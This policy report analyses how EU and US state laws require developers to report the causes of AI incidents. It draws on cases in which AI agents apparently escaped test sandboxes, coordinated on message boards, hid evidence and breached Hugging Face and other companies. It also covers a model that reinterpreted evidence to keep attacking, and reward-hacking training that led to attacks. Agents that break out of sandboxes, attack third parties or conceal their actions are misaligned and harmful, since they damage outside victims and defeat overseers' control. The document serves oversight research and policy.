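The other models failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In July, Anthropic had presented it as a hopeful sign that the internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But in replays from that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

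That result also weakens Google's defence. Gemini reportedly stopped in all three of its breaches, which is better than stopping in one, but Google would need similar replays to show that this wasn't just luck.

Anthropic summarises the problem as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The company searched its training records for the root cause of the biased reasoning but found no definitive one. Mild examples fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, so the rewards did not seem to be encouraging biased reasoning.

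The most useful evidence concerns training that Anthropic left out of the released Mythos 5, an omission it now calls a mistake. Anthropic had made two versions of the model and trained only one on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic later returned to a checkpoint from the middle of training and continued from there with a wider set of these tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

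This explanation goes further than OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, because it compares two ways of training the same model and identifies the decision that favoured one of them. But it does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had worse average scores for biased reasoning, yet they took severely harmful actions in just over 20% of runs of a simulated version of the hacking test, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the recklessness, which Anthropic investigated less closely in training.

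Another Anthropic experiment supports OpenAI's theory that rewards for cheating led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did. Since Mythos 5 was among those models, a clean result in this simulation is little assurance that a model will not attack real companies.

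Anthropic also found that, in the four incidents in Irregular's environments, Claude never coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal evidence. Agents running mostly on Mythos 5 did both in AISI's test, which Anthropic left for a later assessment.

### A public institute and a hired tester

AISI published its findings a week after the alert. It named the models, gave the number of runs for the two that had misbehaved, and admitted its errors. For example, it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. AISI had some reason to play the incident down because the test was its own, but it had no client to protect.

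Irregular says it waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but it does not name them. The account is undated. If it appeared before 18 September, either Irregular did not count Google as a relevant customer or it was mistaken about who had commented. A contractor that exposed a client's failures might break its contract or lose the business, so Irregular's silence is understandable. But that silence kept the public from learning what had happened to three hacked companies for as long as Google preferred.

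A government institute such as AISI depends on developers for access, and they can decline, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 in September. AISI also has no training records, so it could explain how its test had made the behaviour possible, but only Anthropic could investigate how Mythos 5 had acquired the tendency.

Contracts could give hired testers some of the institute's freedom by letting them publish after a fixed period. Google's own security researchers at Project Zero normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. With the same 90-day period starting in late July, Irregular could have disclosed the Gemini breaches in late October, even if no journalist had asked.

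## What the European Union requires a report to say about causes

When a developer learns of a serious incident, from its own logs or from a tester, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act governs what it must tell the AI Office. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". It mentions corrective measures but not causes, so a developer could conclude that it may submit a remediation narrative, which describes the incident and lists the repairs without explaining the cause.

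The words "relevant information" might still cover the cause. EU laws open with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 115* uses the slightly broader phrase "any relevant information", but it doesn't mention causes either. It does cover serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, which somewhat supports the Commission in its dispute with lawyers over testing.

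Developers that signed the Code of Practice have accepted a much more detailed list.

### The nine items in Commitment 9

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the Code's rules on safety and security. Under Commitment 9, a signatory must give the AI Office at least the following information about a serious incident:

1. when it began and ended
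2. the harm it caused and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it, directly or indirectly
4. the model involved
5. a description of the material that shows how the model was involved
6. what the signatory has done, or intends to do, in response
7. what the signatory recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis
9. any patterns from monitoring after release that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses

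The first report must contain items 1 to 7, which cover what happened and what the signatory is doing about it. The root cause analysis and the patterns can come later, so the signatory does not have to tell the AI Office in the first days why the model behaved as it did.

The root cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. In the invented case of the agent that used an open network route, the outputs would be the commands it issued, and the inputs would be its task and prompt. The failed safeguards would be the network isolation and the monitoring alerts that nobody acted on.

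The training reward does not fit neatly under either inputs or safeguards. But under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum list, so the developer must also cover other factors that contributed to the outputs. A reward that made the agent more likely to take the route is clearly one of those factors, so an analysis that omits it is incomplete.

Management failures may also count as safeguard failures, because the glossary's definition of safeguards includes governance measures, such as assigning responsibility for managing risks. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the agents' message board on 27 June and let the test continue. If that decision departed from procedures OpenAI had adopted under the Code, its root cause analysis should explain how. If OpenAI had no procedure for such a case, it could argue that no safeguard had failed, although the lack of a procedure would be a contributing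 factor.

The Code does not define "root cause", so a long, unranked list of contributing factors might satisfy the wording of item 8.

The item on patterns covers only monitoring "after release", which excludes tests of a model that has never been on the market. If the agents that took control of Artifactory ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI's discovery of this on 4 July would therefore belong in the account of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face attack, not under patterns.

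### "To the best of their knowledge"

Signatories have to provide all nine items only "to the best of their knowledge". If they lack some of the information, they must say so in the report. A developer can therefore report quickly without guessing, but a final report can also truthfully give the cause as unknown.

The Code limits the excuse of not knowing the cause by requiring signatories to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. Anthropic, for example, searched its training records for the root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definitive one, so it could report that result and describe the search. A developer that had never looked at its training records could not use the excuse in the same way.

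The rules are less clear about how hard a developer must look for causes. A report's level of detail must suit the severity of the incident, and the investigation must inform the developer's assessment of systemic risk, the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose. Samwald and colleagues do not say whether this could require an expensive experiment, such as training a second model without the suspected rewards. A small breach probably would not justify one. After an attack on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, the AI Office could reasonably object if a developer had a plausible explanation and did not try to test it.

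Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse, because the Code lets a signatory redact a report only as far as other EU law requires, and Article 55(3) protects trade secrets that providers give to the authorities. A developer can therefore describe its training methods to the AI Office without revealing them to competitors. But this confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether a report contains a serious explanation.

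### The deadlines

The time allowed for the first report depends on the kind of incident, and it starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights

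The Code allows exceptions only in "exceptional circumstances". A signatory cannot wait for proof that its model caused the harm, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The signatory must report the link between the model and the harm early, but has more time to explain the root cause. Investigators may establish within hours that a model broke into a server and still be unsure months later why it did so.

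After the first report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Each update must correct the earlier report and add any new information. The final report, with all nine items, must reach the AI Office within 60 days of the resolution.

Under the Code's glossary (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. This definition does not require the signatory to have found the cause. It also gives the signatory considerable control over when the 60 days begin, since the Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident.

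### The Hugging Face breach on the Code's timetable

OpenAI's report to the Commission about the breach is not public. The table shows the latest dates the Code would have allowed, assuming that the Code covered the breach, that OpenAI sent each report on the last permitted day, and that it resolved the incident on 30 October, which is an invented date.

| Date | Event or deadline | What OpenAI would owe |
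|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2026 | Security staff trace the attack to OpenAI's agents | The five-day period begins |
| 24 July | First report | Items 1 to 7 |
| 21 August | First update | Corrections and any new information, including causes found so far |
| 18 September | Second update | The same, now including what OpenAI published on 26 August |
| 16 October | Third update | The same |
| 30 October | OpenAI resolves the incident | The 60-day period begins |
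| 29 December | Final report | All nine items, including the root cause analysis |
| 29 December 2031 | The five-year retention period for the final report ends | OpenAI may discard it, unless another law requires it to keep it |

On this timetable, OpenAI could submit the complete root cause analysis 163 days after discovering its role, but it could not withhold all its findings until then. Its 18 September update would have had to include the explanation it published on 26 August and correct its July statement about the agents' motive.

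A complete account in the first report of what led to the attack would have included the message board and the 27 June decision to let the test continue. The AI Office would then have known about both by 24 July, weeks before the public did.

OpenAI could object that the people writing the report did not yet know all this. The Code leaves unclear whether "their knowledge" means everything that anyone at the company knows or only what its investigators have gathered. Companies would find it hard to meet the first standard within five days, while the second would let a company report less if its teams did not talk to one another. The duty to update the report makes this ambiguity less serious, provided that the investigators eventually ask the people who have the information.

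The date of resolution is also open to argument. Some of the measures OpenAI announced on 26 August were still in development. If "adopting" a measure means deciding on it, OpenAI could have treated the incident as resolved that day, and its final report would have been due on 25 October. If it means putting the measure into practice, the incident would stay open until those measures were ready, and OpenAI would owe more updates but could postpone the complete analysis. The second reading seems better, because a plan does not reduce risk until someone carries it out.

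The retention rule requires signatories to keep documentation of all relevant information they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The rule preserves evidence that a developer has already collected, but does not expressly require the developer to save every transcript in case one turns out to matter. Samwald and colleagues note in a recital that information may already be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident, and conclude that companies need to keep track of it beforehand.

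### The template and the spokesman

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reports under Article 55, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). So a developer that completes it should have to supply a root cause analysis. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission said the template would make reporting more consistent and transparent.

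The law firm act legal remarks that one would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template lacks one. This matters because a developer may leave root cause analysis out of an initial report but not out of a final one. The AI Office can presumably work out the stage from the dates and its correspondence with the company, but a clear label would make it harder for a developer to submit an early report and never follow it with a final one.

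After confirming that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be "quite precise and accurate about the measures you are aiming to take". TNW, which reported the remarks, takes them as a sign that the Commission is examining the substance of reports.

That is a fair reading, but Regnier was talking about measures. A company could describe its new firewall precisely and accurately without explaining why its agents had tried to get through the old one. His remark suggests that the Commission may notice a thin account of the repairs sooner than a thin account of the cause. But a single remark to journalists does not show that the Commission is indifferent to causes, especially since its template follows a list that includes them.

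### Must a provider outside the Code state causes?

Providers that do not sign the Code may use other appropriate methods to show that they comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. Article 55(2) requires those that follow neither an approved code nor a European technical standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Whether such a provider must state causes depends on how one reads "relevant information" and "adequate".

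The argument that it must runs as follows:

1. Article 55(1)(c) binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, including those that have not signed the Code.
2. Information about an incident is relevant if the AI Office needs it to judge whether the incident could recur and whether the proposed measures would prevent that.
3. The AI Office cannot judge either of these properly if the provider withholds what it knows about the cause.
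4. The Commission accepts the Code, which includes a root cause analysis, as an adequate way to comply.
5. A report that omitted known causes would leave the AI Office much worse off than a report under the Code, so it would not be an adequate alternative.

A provider outside the Code could answer with an argument of its own:

1. The duty to report comes from the Act, which mentions corrective measures and does not mention causes.
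2. The lawmakers referred to "the causes of the incident" in Article 73, on high-risk systems, so they probably left causes out of Article 55 on purpose.
3. The Code is voluntary, and its list binds only the companies that accepted it.
4. The right to use alternative means would be worthless if a provider had to reproduce the Code item by item.
5. A provider therefore complies if it describes the incident accurately and reports its corrective measures.

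The comparison with Article 73 is the weakest part of the provider's case. Article 73 mentions causes in a rule about preserving evidence, not in a list of what a report must contain, so it is little evidence of what the lawmakers meant to leave out of reports under Article 55.

The provider has a stronger argument that it need not copy the Code. Samwald and colleagues themselves write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Code cannot state exactly what the Act requires. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. The Commission may come to use it that way, but a common practice among signatories does not automatically become a legal duty for everyone else.

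Still, the first argument does not really depend on the Code. If a company knows that its training rewarded agents for breaking out of sandboxes, that fact bears directly on whether its new network controls will be enough, and it is hard to see how it could be irrelevant to an incident in which agents broke out. The duty to assess systemic risks supports the same conclusion, because Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes their "sources".

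The case is harder if the provider does not know the cause. Article 55(1)(c) requires it to keep track of, document and report relevant information, but does not expressly require it to investigate. The Commission could argue that the duty to assess risks requires an investigation, since a provider can hardly assess the chance of another breach without asking why the last one happened. But that duty concerns how the provider manages risk, and the Commission would need a further argument to require the resulting analysis in the incident report.

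The most defensible reading is therefore that a provider outside the Code must disclose causes it knows or seriously suspects, but need not produce an analysis in the Code's form or on its timetable. A provider that omits the cause also risks a formal request for information from the Commission. This reading will remain uncertain until the Commission publishes its position on providers outside the Code or a court interprets the article.

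### The stricter rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must normally report to authorities in the country where the incident occurred. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, sets the same deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days as the Code does for comparable harm, but has no five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

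After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and the system "without delay". The investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. Article 73 makes investigation a legal duty, whereas under Article 55 the duty has to be inferred and under the Code signatories promise to investigate. But Article 73 does not expressly require the provider to report the root cause it finds. The European Commission's draft form for these reports, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have a field for the root cause in the final report. It also has boxes for marking a report as initial, follow-up or final, which the template for general-purpose models, as act legal describes it, does not.

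To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider does not need their permission, but telling them first gives them a chance to ask for a copy of the system or send someone to inspect it.

The rule in Article 73 would probably not have saved the most important evidence in OpenAI's case, even if it had applied to general-purpose models. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and erased the agents' first message board. OpenAI could have said that this was a repair and not an investigation, or that Artifactory, as a package store, is not part of the AI system. Both arguments fit the article's wording. To prevent developers from deleting the records that explain an incident while fixing it, a rule for frontier models would have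 to cover repairs and the surrounding test environment, with an exception for urgent steps to stop an attack.

The Code requires a signatory to keep the documents it gathers, but not the model itself. Nothing in Commitment 9 prevents the signatory from retraining or deleting the model before anyone else has examined it.

### When Article 73 takes effect

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay applies to obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* contains no exception for that chapter.

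The article probably has little or no practical effect yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products, such as machinery. Until then, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense and so nothing to report. This conclusion comes from reading the provisions together, and the Commission could disagree.

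Some frontier developers will eventually have duties under both articles. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office will supervise the system and receive serious incident reports about it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The same officials could then receive one report about a failure in the model and another about the failure's effects in a product. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies with both duties to align their reporting where possible.

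The Commission has been slow to explain what reports under Article 73 should contain. The Act required it to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it was taking comments on its draft until 7 November. A later Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, listed the guidance among the documents it would develop during 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even the final version may not help frontier developers much, because the draft by the European Commission (2025) expressly leaves out reports under Article 55.

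## What American law requires a report to say about causes

A frontier developer that reports a critical safety incident to California does not have to explain what caused the incident or what the company has done to prevent another. New York and Illinois copied California's list of what a report must contain, so the same will be true there when their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice could therefore have to give the AI Office a root cause analysis but send the states only a few sentences about the same failure.

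### Four items and a deadline

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the state's reporting mechanism must cover four items:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short and plain statement describing it
4. whether it involved internal use of a frontier model

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same four items, almost word for word.

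The second item concerns the legal definition, not the cause of the incident. A developer could write that it lost control of a model and that someone died as a result, without having to explain why it lost control. The law comes closest to requiring a cause for incidents of deception, because the developer has to describe how the model got around its controls. That description would probably reveal the immediate cause and perhaps a failed safeguard, but not the training or management decisions behind them.

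| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
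| Must the report give a cause? | No | No | No |
| Must it give corrective measures? | No | No | No |
| Information discovered later | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report |

All three laws require a developer to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must notify an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police, but the laws do not list what the disclosure must contain.

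*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour limit a marked departure from California's law. The states also differ on when the reporting period begins. In California, a developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has settled whether its model deceived it, which might take weeks. In New York and Illinois, the period begins once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Those two states will therefore probably receive reports sooner, when the developer knows less about the cause.

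All three laws say only that a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so one that found the root cause a month later could keep it to itself. The Code of Practice would require that developer to update the AI Office. Leaving the cause out of an early report would make sense if a fuller report had to follow.

New York could change this without a new law. The RAISE Act allows the new office to adopt rules and to consider further reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". A rule requiring a root cause analysis within, say, 60 days would qualify. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such express power. It could add a question about causes to its form, since SB 53 lists what the form must include without forbidding additions. But a developer could object that the law doesn't require it to answer. That objection would be stronger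 in Illinois, because the act there separately lists what the developer's own disclosure must contain.

How little these reports must contain matters well beyond the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together have created a de facto national standard. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major one. An unreleased model might fall outside New York's law, which covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a model trained and tested entirely in California attacked a server in New York, New York would have to argue that the model was "operating" in the state at the time.

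### The Hugging Face breach on California's form

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a report. Suppose, though, that OpenAI had accepted that it fell within the deception category. Its security staff traced the attack to its agents on 19 July, so the report would have been due by 3 August. These invented answers would have covered all four items:

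1. Date: 8 to 13 July 2026.
2. Reasons it qualifies: AI agents used deceptive techniques to get round our controls during a test that was not designed to elicit deception. They then carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.
3. Description: The agents left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's servers.
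4. Internal use: Yes.

OpenAI could have added that it had fixed the flaw in its package software, but it would not have had to. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a useful report on the breach would answer, including some from the researcher Stephen Casper. The table condenses their list and compares these four answers with what OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators had published by 26 August.

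| Question | Do the four answers cover it? | What the public knew by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| How secure was the sandbox, and how hard was it to escape? | No | Agents shared a login and exploited flaws in Artifactory |
| What prompts and incentives did the task involve? | No | The instructions warned that only one method of attack would work, and some tasks were impossible |
| How did the safeguards differ from those on public models? | Partly, since the fourth answer reveals internal use | OpenAI had switched off its misuse classifiers |
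| How hard was it to regain control? | No | Agents were back online within about a day of the tests restarting |
| How did OpenAI detect the breach, and how long did it take? | No | An alert led staff to the agents eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| Did OpenAI's monitoring work? | No | The monitors that scan models' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| Had anything similar happened before? | No | Agents had been using message boards and reaching the internet since May |
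| How quickly did OpenAI warn those affected? | No | It informed Hugging Face on 20 July |
| When will testing restart, and with what safeguards? | No | OpenAI had announced dozens of measures, some still in development |
| Is any of the harm continuing? | Partly, since the first answer gives an end date | Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July |
| What is still uncertain about the models and the fixes? | No | The role of training was plausible but unproven |

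Nine of the 11 questions stay unanswered. The question about earlier events is especially important for judging whether the breach could happen again. The state would have read about one six-day attack without learning that OpenAI's agents had been finding ways onto the internet for two months.

The state would not have learned how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, because the form requires the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. If OpenAI had filed on 3 August, an official who assumed it had met the deadline could have worked out that it discovered the breach no earlier than 19 July.

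OpenAI answered most of these questions voluntarily, 23 days after the invented report would have been due. Another developer could have reported only the four items. The list of questions covers the incentives in the task but not the behaviour that the developer had rewarded in training, which OpenAI's explanation suggests was a cause. It also doesn't directly cover why staff who saw a warning let the test continue. A state that adopted the list would need to add both questions if it wanted reports to identify root causes.

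### Other duties that might bring out a cause

All three states also require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though in Illinois this starts in 2028. The framework describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and what it does about models that circumvent oversight during internal use. If a developer's framework promised a root cause analysis after every incident, the developer would have to carry one out but would not have to send the result to anyone.

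A developer could reveal more when it changes its framework, because it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material modification. If OpenAI added its new rule on pausing tests after severe alerts to its framework, and the change was material, it would have to explain the reason publicly. An honest explanation would mention that staff had let a test continue after an alert. But the laws do not set a minimum level of detail, so "to strengthen our incident response" might be enough.

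Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. These summaries might mention a breach during testing. The requirement does not apply to a model that the developer never releases, such as a research model it locks away after an incident.

Summaries of risk from internal use partly fill that gap. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose the other schedule, while New York's office must agree to it. The developer must send these summaries even if there has been no incident or harm, so they could include near misses and alarming test results that don't count as critical safety incidents.

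The weakness is that the state receives summaries only of assessments the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it, companies have an incentive to do it less rigorously or skip it. A developer that never investigated why its agents kept leaving the sandbox would have no findings to summarise.

### What employees may disclose

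Employees may know of a cause that the company has left out of its report. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

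SB 53 does not require a report to give the cause, so leaving it out does not in itself break the law. An employee who revealed the real cause would therefore usually have to base any claim to whistleblower protection on the danger it posed. For example, if the company was still training models with a reward that had led agents to break out, the employee would need reason to think the reward created a risk on the scale of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A colleague on the training team might know more about the reward but not count as a covered employee, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

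Large developers in California must also let covered employees raise these concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and normally share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. This could help when staff notice something their leaders miss, as happened at OpenAI before the July attack. A quarterly report would have been too slow to stop that attack, but it might have led the board to ask about the cause afterwards.

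Illinois has whistleblower protections too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The RAISE Act contains none of its own.

### When an incomplete explanation becomes misleading

All three laws prohibit a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its safety framework. The laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

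The prohibition could apply to a blog post, because it is not limited to formal reports. A developer's statement that it had eliminated the cause of a breakout would be false if its own investigators had told it that the cause lay in training and was still there. A description of fixes is harder to challenge, because a statement such as "We have closed the vulnerability and added monitoring" may be literally true and still give readers the impression that the problem is over. A state could call it misleading, but would have to show that the impression was material and concerned catastrophic risk, not just the security of one server.

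OpenAI's assurance of 28 July shows how difficult this could be. It was accurate about Hugging Face but left out the Astra-related model involved in the breach of OpenAI's own systems. Whether the omission was legally misleading would depend partly on what OpenAI knew at the time, and on whether a statement about one breach counts as a statement about catastrophic risk.

The prohibition also gives a cautious developer a reason to report only the date and a short description, which carries almost no legal risk. Adding a theory of the cause creates a small risk if the theory turns out to be wrong, although the good-faith exception should protect an honest hypothesis.

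### Who may read a report

Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. California's legislature justified the exemption by finding that the reports could contain information that might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption covers the state's copy and does not stop a developer from publishing its own.

In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The Illinois rules are almost identical. New York's office has more freedom to share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

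Neither the victim of an attack nor other developers have a right to see the report. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, but the states only have to review reports that developers submit.

California and Illinois have stricter rules for summaries of internal-use risk. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the provisions on sharing incident reports do not mention them. New York's office may pass the summaries on. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing because the summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security, and the federal government is better placed than a state agency to act on it.

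Each state will also produce an annual report for its lawmakers with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's duty begins on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 1 January 2028, while Illinois must produce its first report by 1 January 2029. Other developers are unlikely to learn much about causes from these reports, because the incident reports they summarise do not have to include causes. If only one company reports an incident in a year, the state may also struggle to describe it without identifying the company.

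*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. An incident report that gives only a date and a short description leaves officials very little to verify.

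### Federal duties apply to particular kinds of harm

Federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model, but other laws may cover its consequences, and Merken and Scarcella list several. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, a public company that judges a cybersecurity incident to be material, meaning important to investors, has four business days to disclose it. The company must describe what kind of incident it was, when it happened, how far it reached and how it is likely to affect the business, but the SEC rules, like the state laws, do not list the cause. Private companies have no such duty, and neither do public companies that decide an incident is not material.

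All 50 states also require companies to notify people of breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information, and some federal laws do the same for industries such as healthcare and finance. The company that suffers the breach must give the notice. After an attack like the one in July, that company could be the victim, which can explain how the agents got in but not why another company's model attacked it.

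The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could act against a developer that concealed known security weaknesses or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards. Its power over deceptive practices is not limited to catastrophic risks, so it might cover a misleading account of a smaller incident that the state laws would miss. But that power does not require developers to report incidents routinely.

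### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories to audits, and an auditor might well ask why a test went wrong. But the accord is voluntary, so a signatory could refuse to answer without breaking the law. An earlier executive order also set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power brings a model under it, according to Crowell & Moring.

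Several bills would go further. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. Developers of designated models would have seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. This would include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even without proof that anyone was hurt, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers would also have to send supplemental disclosures as they learned more, while the states make these optional. The announcement does not mention causes, but a mandatory follow-up would naturally include them.

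The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's backers, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December.

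Three Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were also discussing a separate "duty of care" in September, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer that had just had a serious breach could hardly prove this without discussing its cause.

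None of these proposals had become law by late November, and some could weaken the state rules. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who worked with Obernolte on the House package, told Saxena that the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress replaced those laws with a reporting duty that did not cover causes, New York could lose its power to adopt a rule requiring reports to cover them.

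## How regulators can check what they are told

Even if a law requires a developer to explain what caused a failure, officials have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The developer holds the transcripts, the model and the training records, and it has usually settled on an explanation before anyone outside has seen them. It may also not know what happened. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November 2026 that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. She also said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Regulators therefore have to look for honest mistakes as well as concealment.

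### One explanation, five claims

Suppose a developer reports that its agent left a sandbox through an unknown flaw in the package store, that training had taught the agent to work round obstacles, and that staff did not recognise the alert. The developer also says that it has fixed the flaw and that its public models are unaffected. An official would need different evidence to check each of these claims.

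| Claim | Evidence that would check it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got out through an unknown flaw | Network logs, and an attempt to repeat the escape on a copy of the old package store | The developer, though the store's maker can confirm that the flaw existed |
| Training taught the agent to work round obstacles | Records of which behaviour earned rewards, and a comparison with a model trained without those rewards | The developer |
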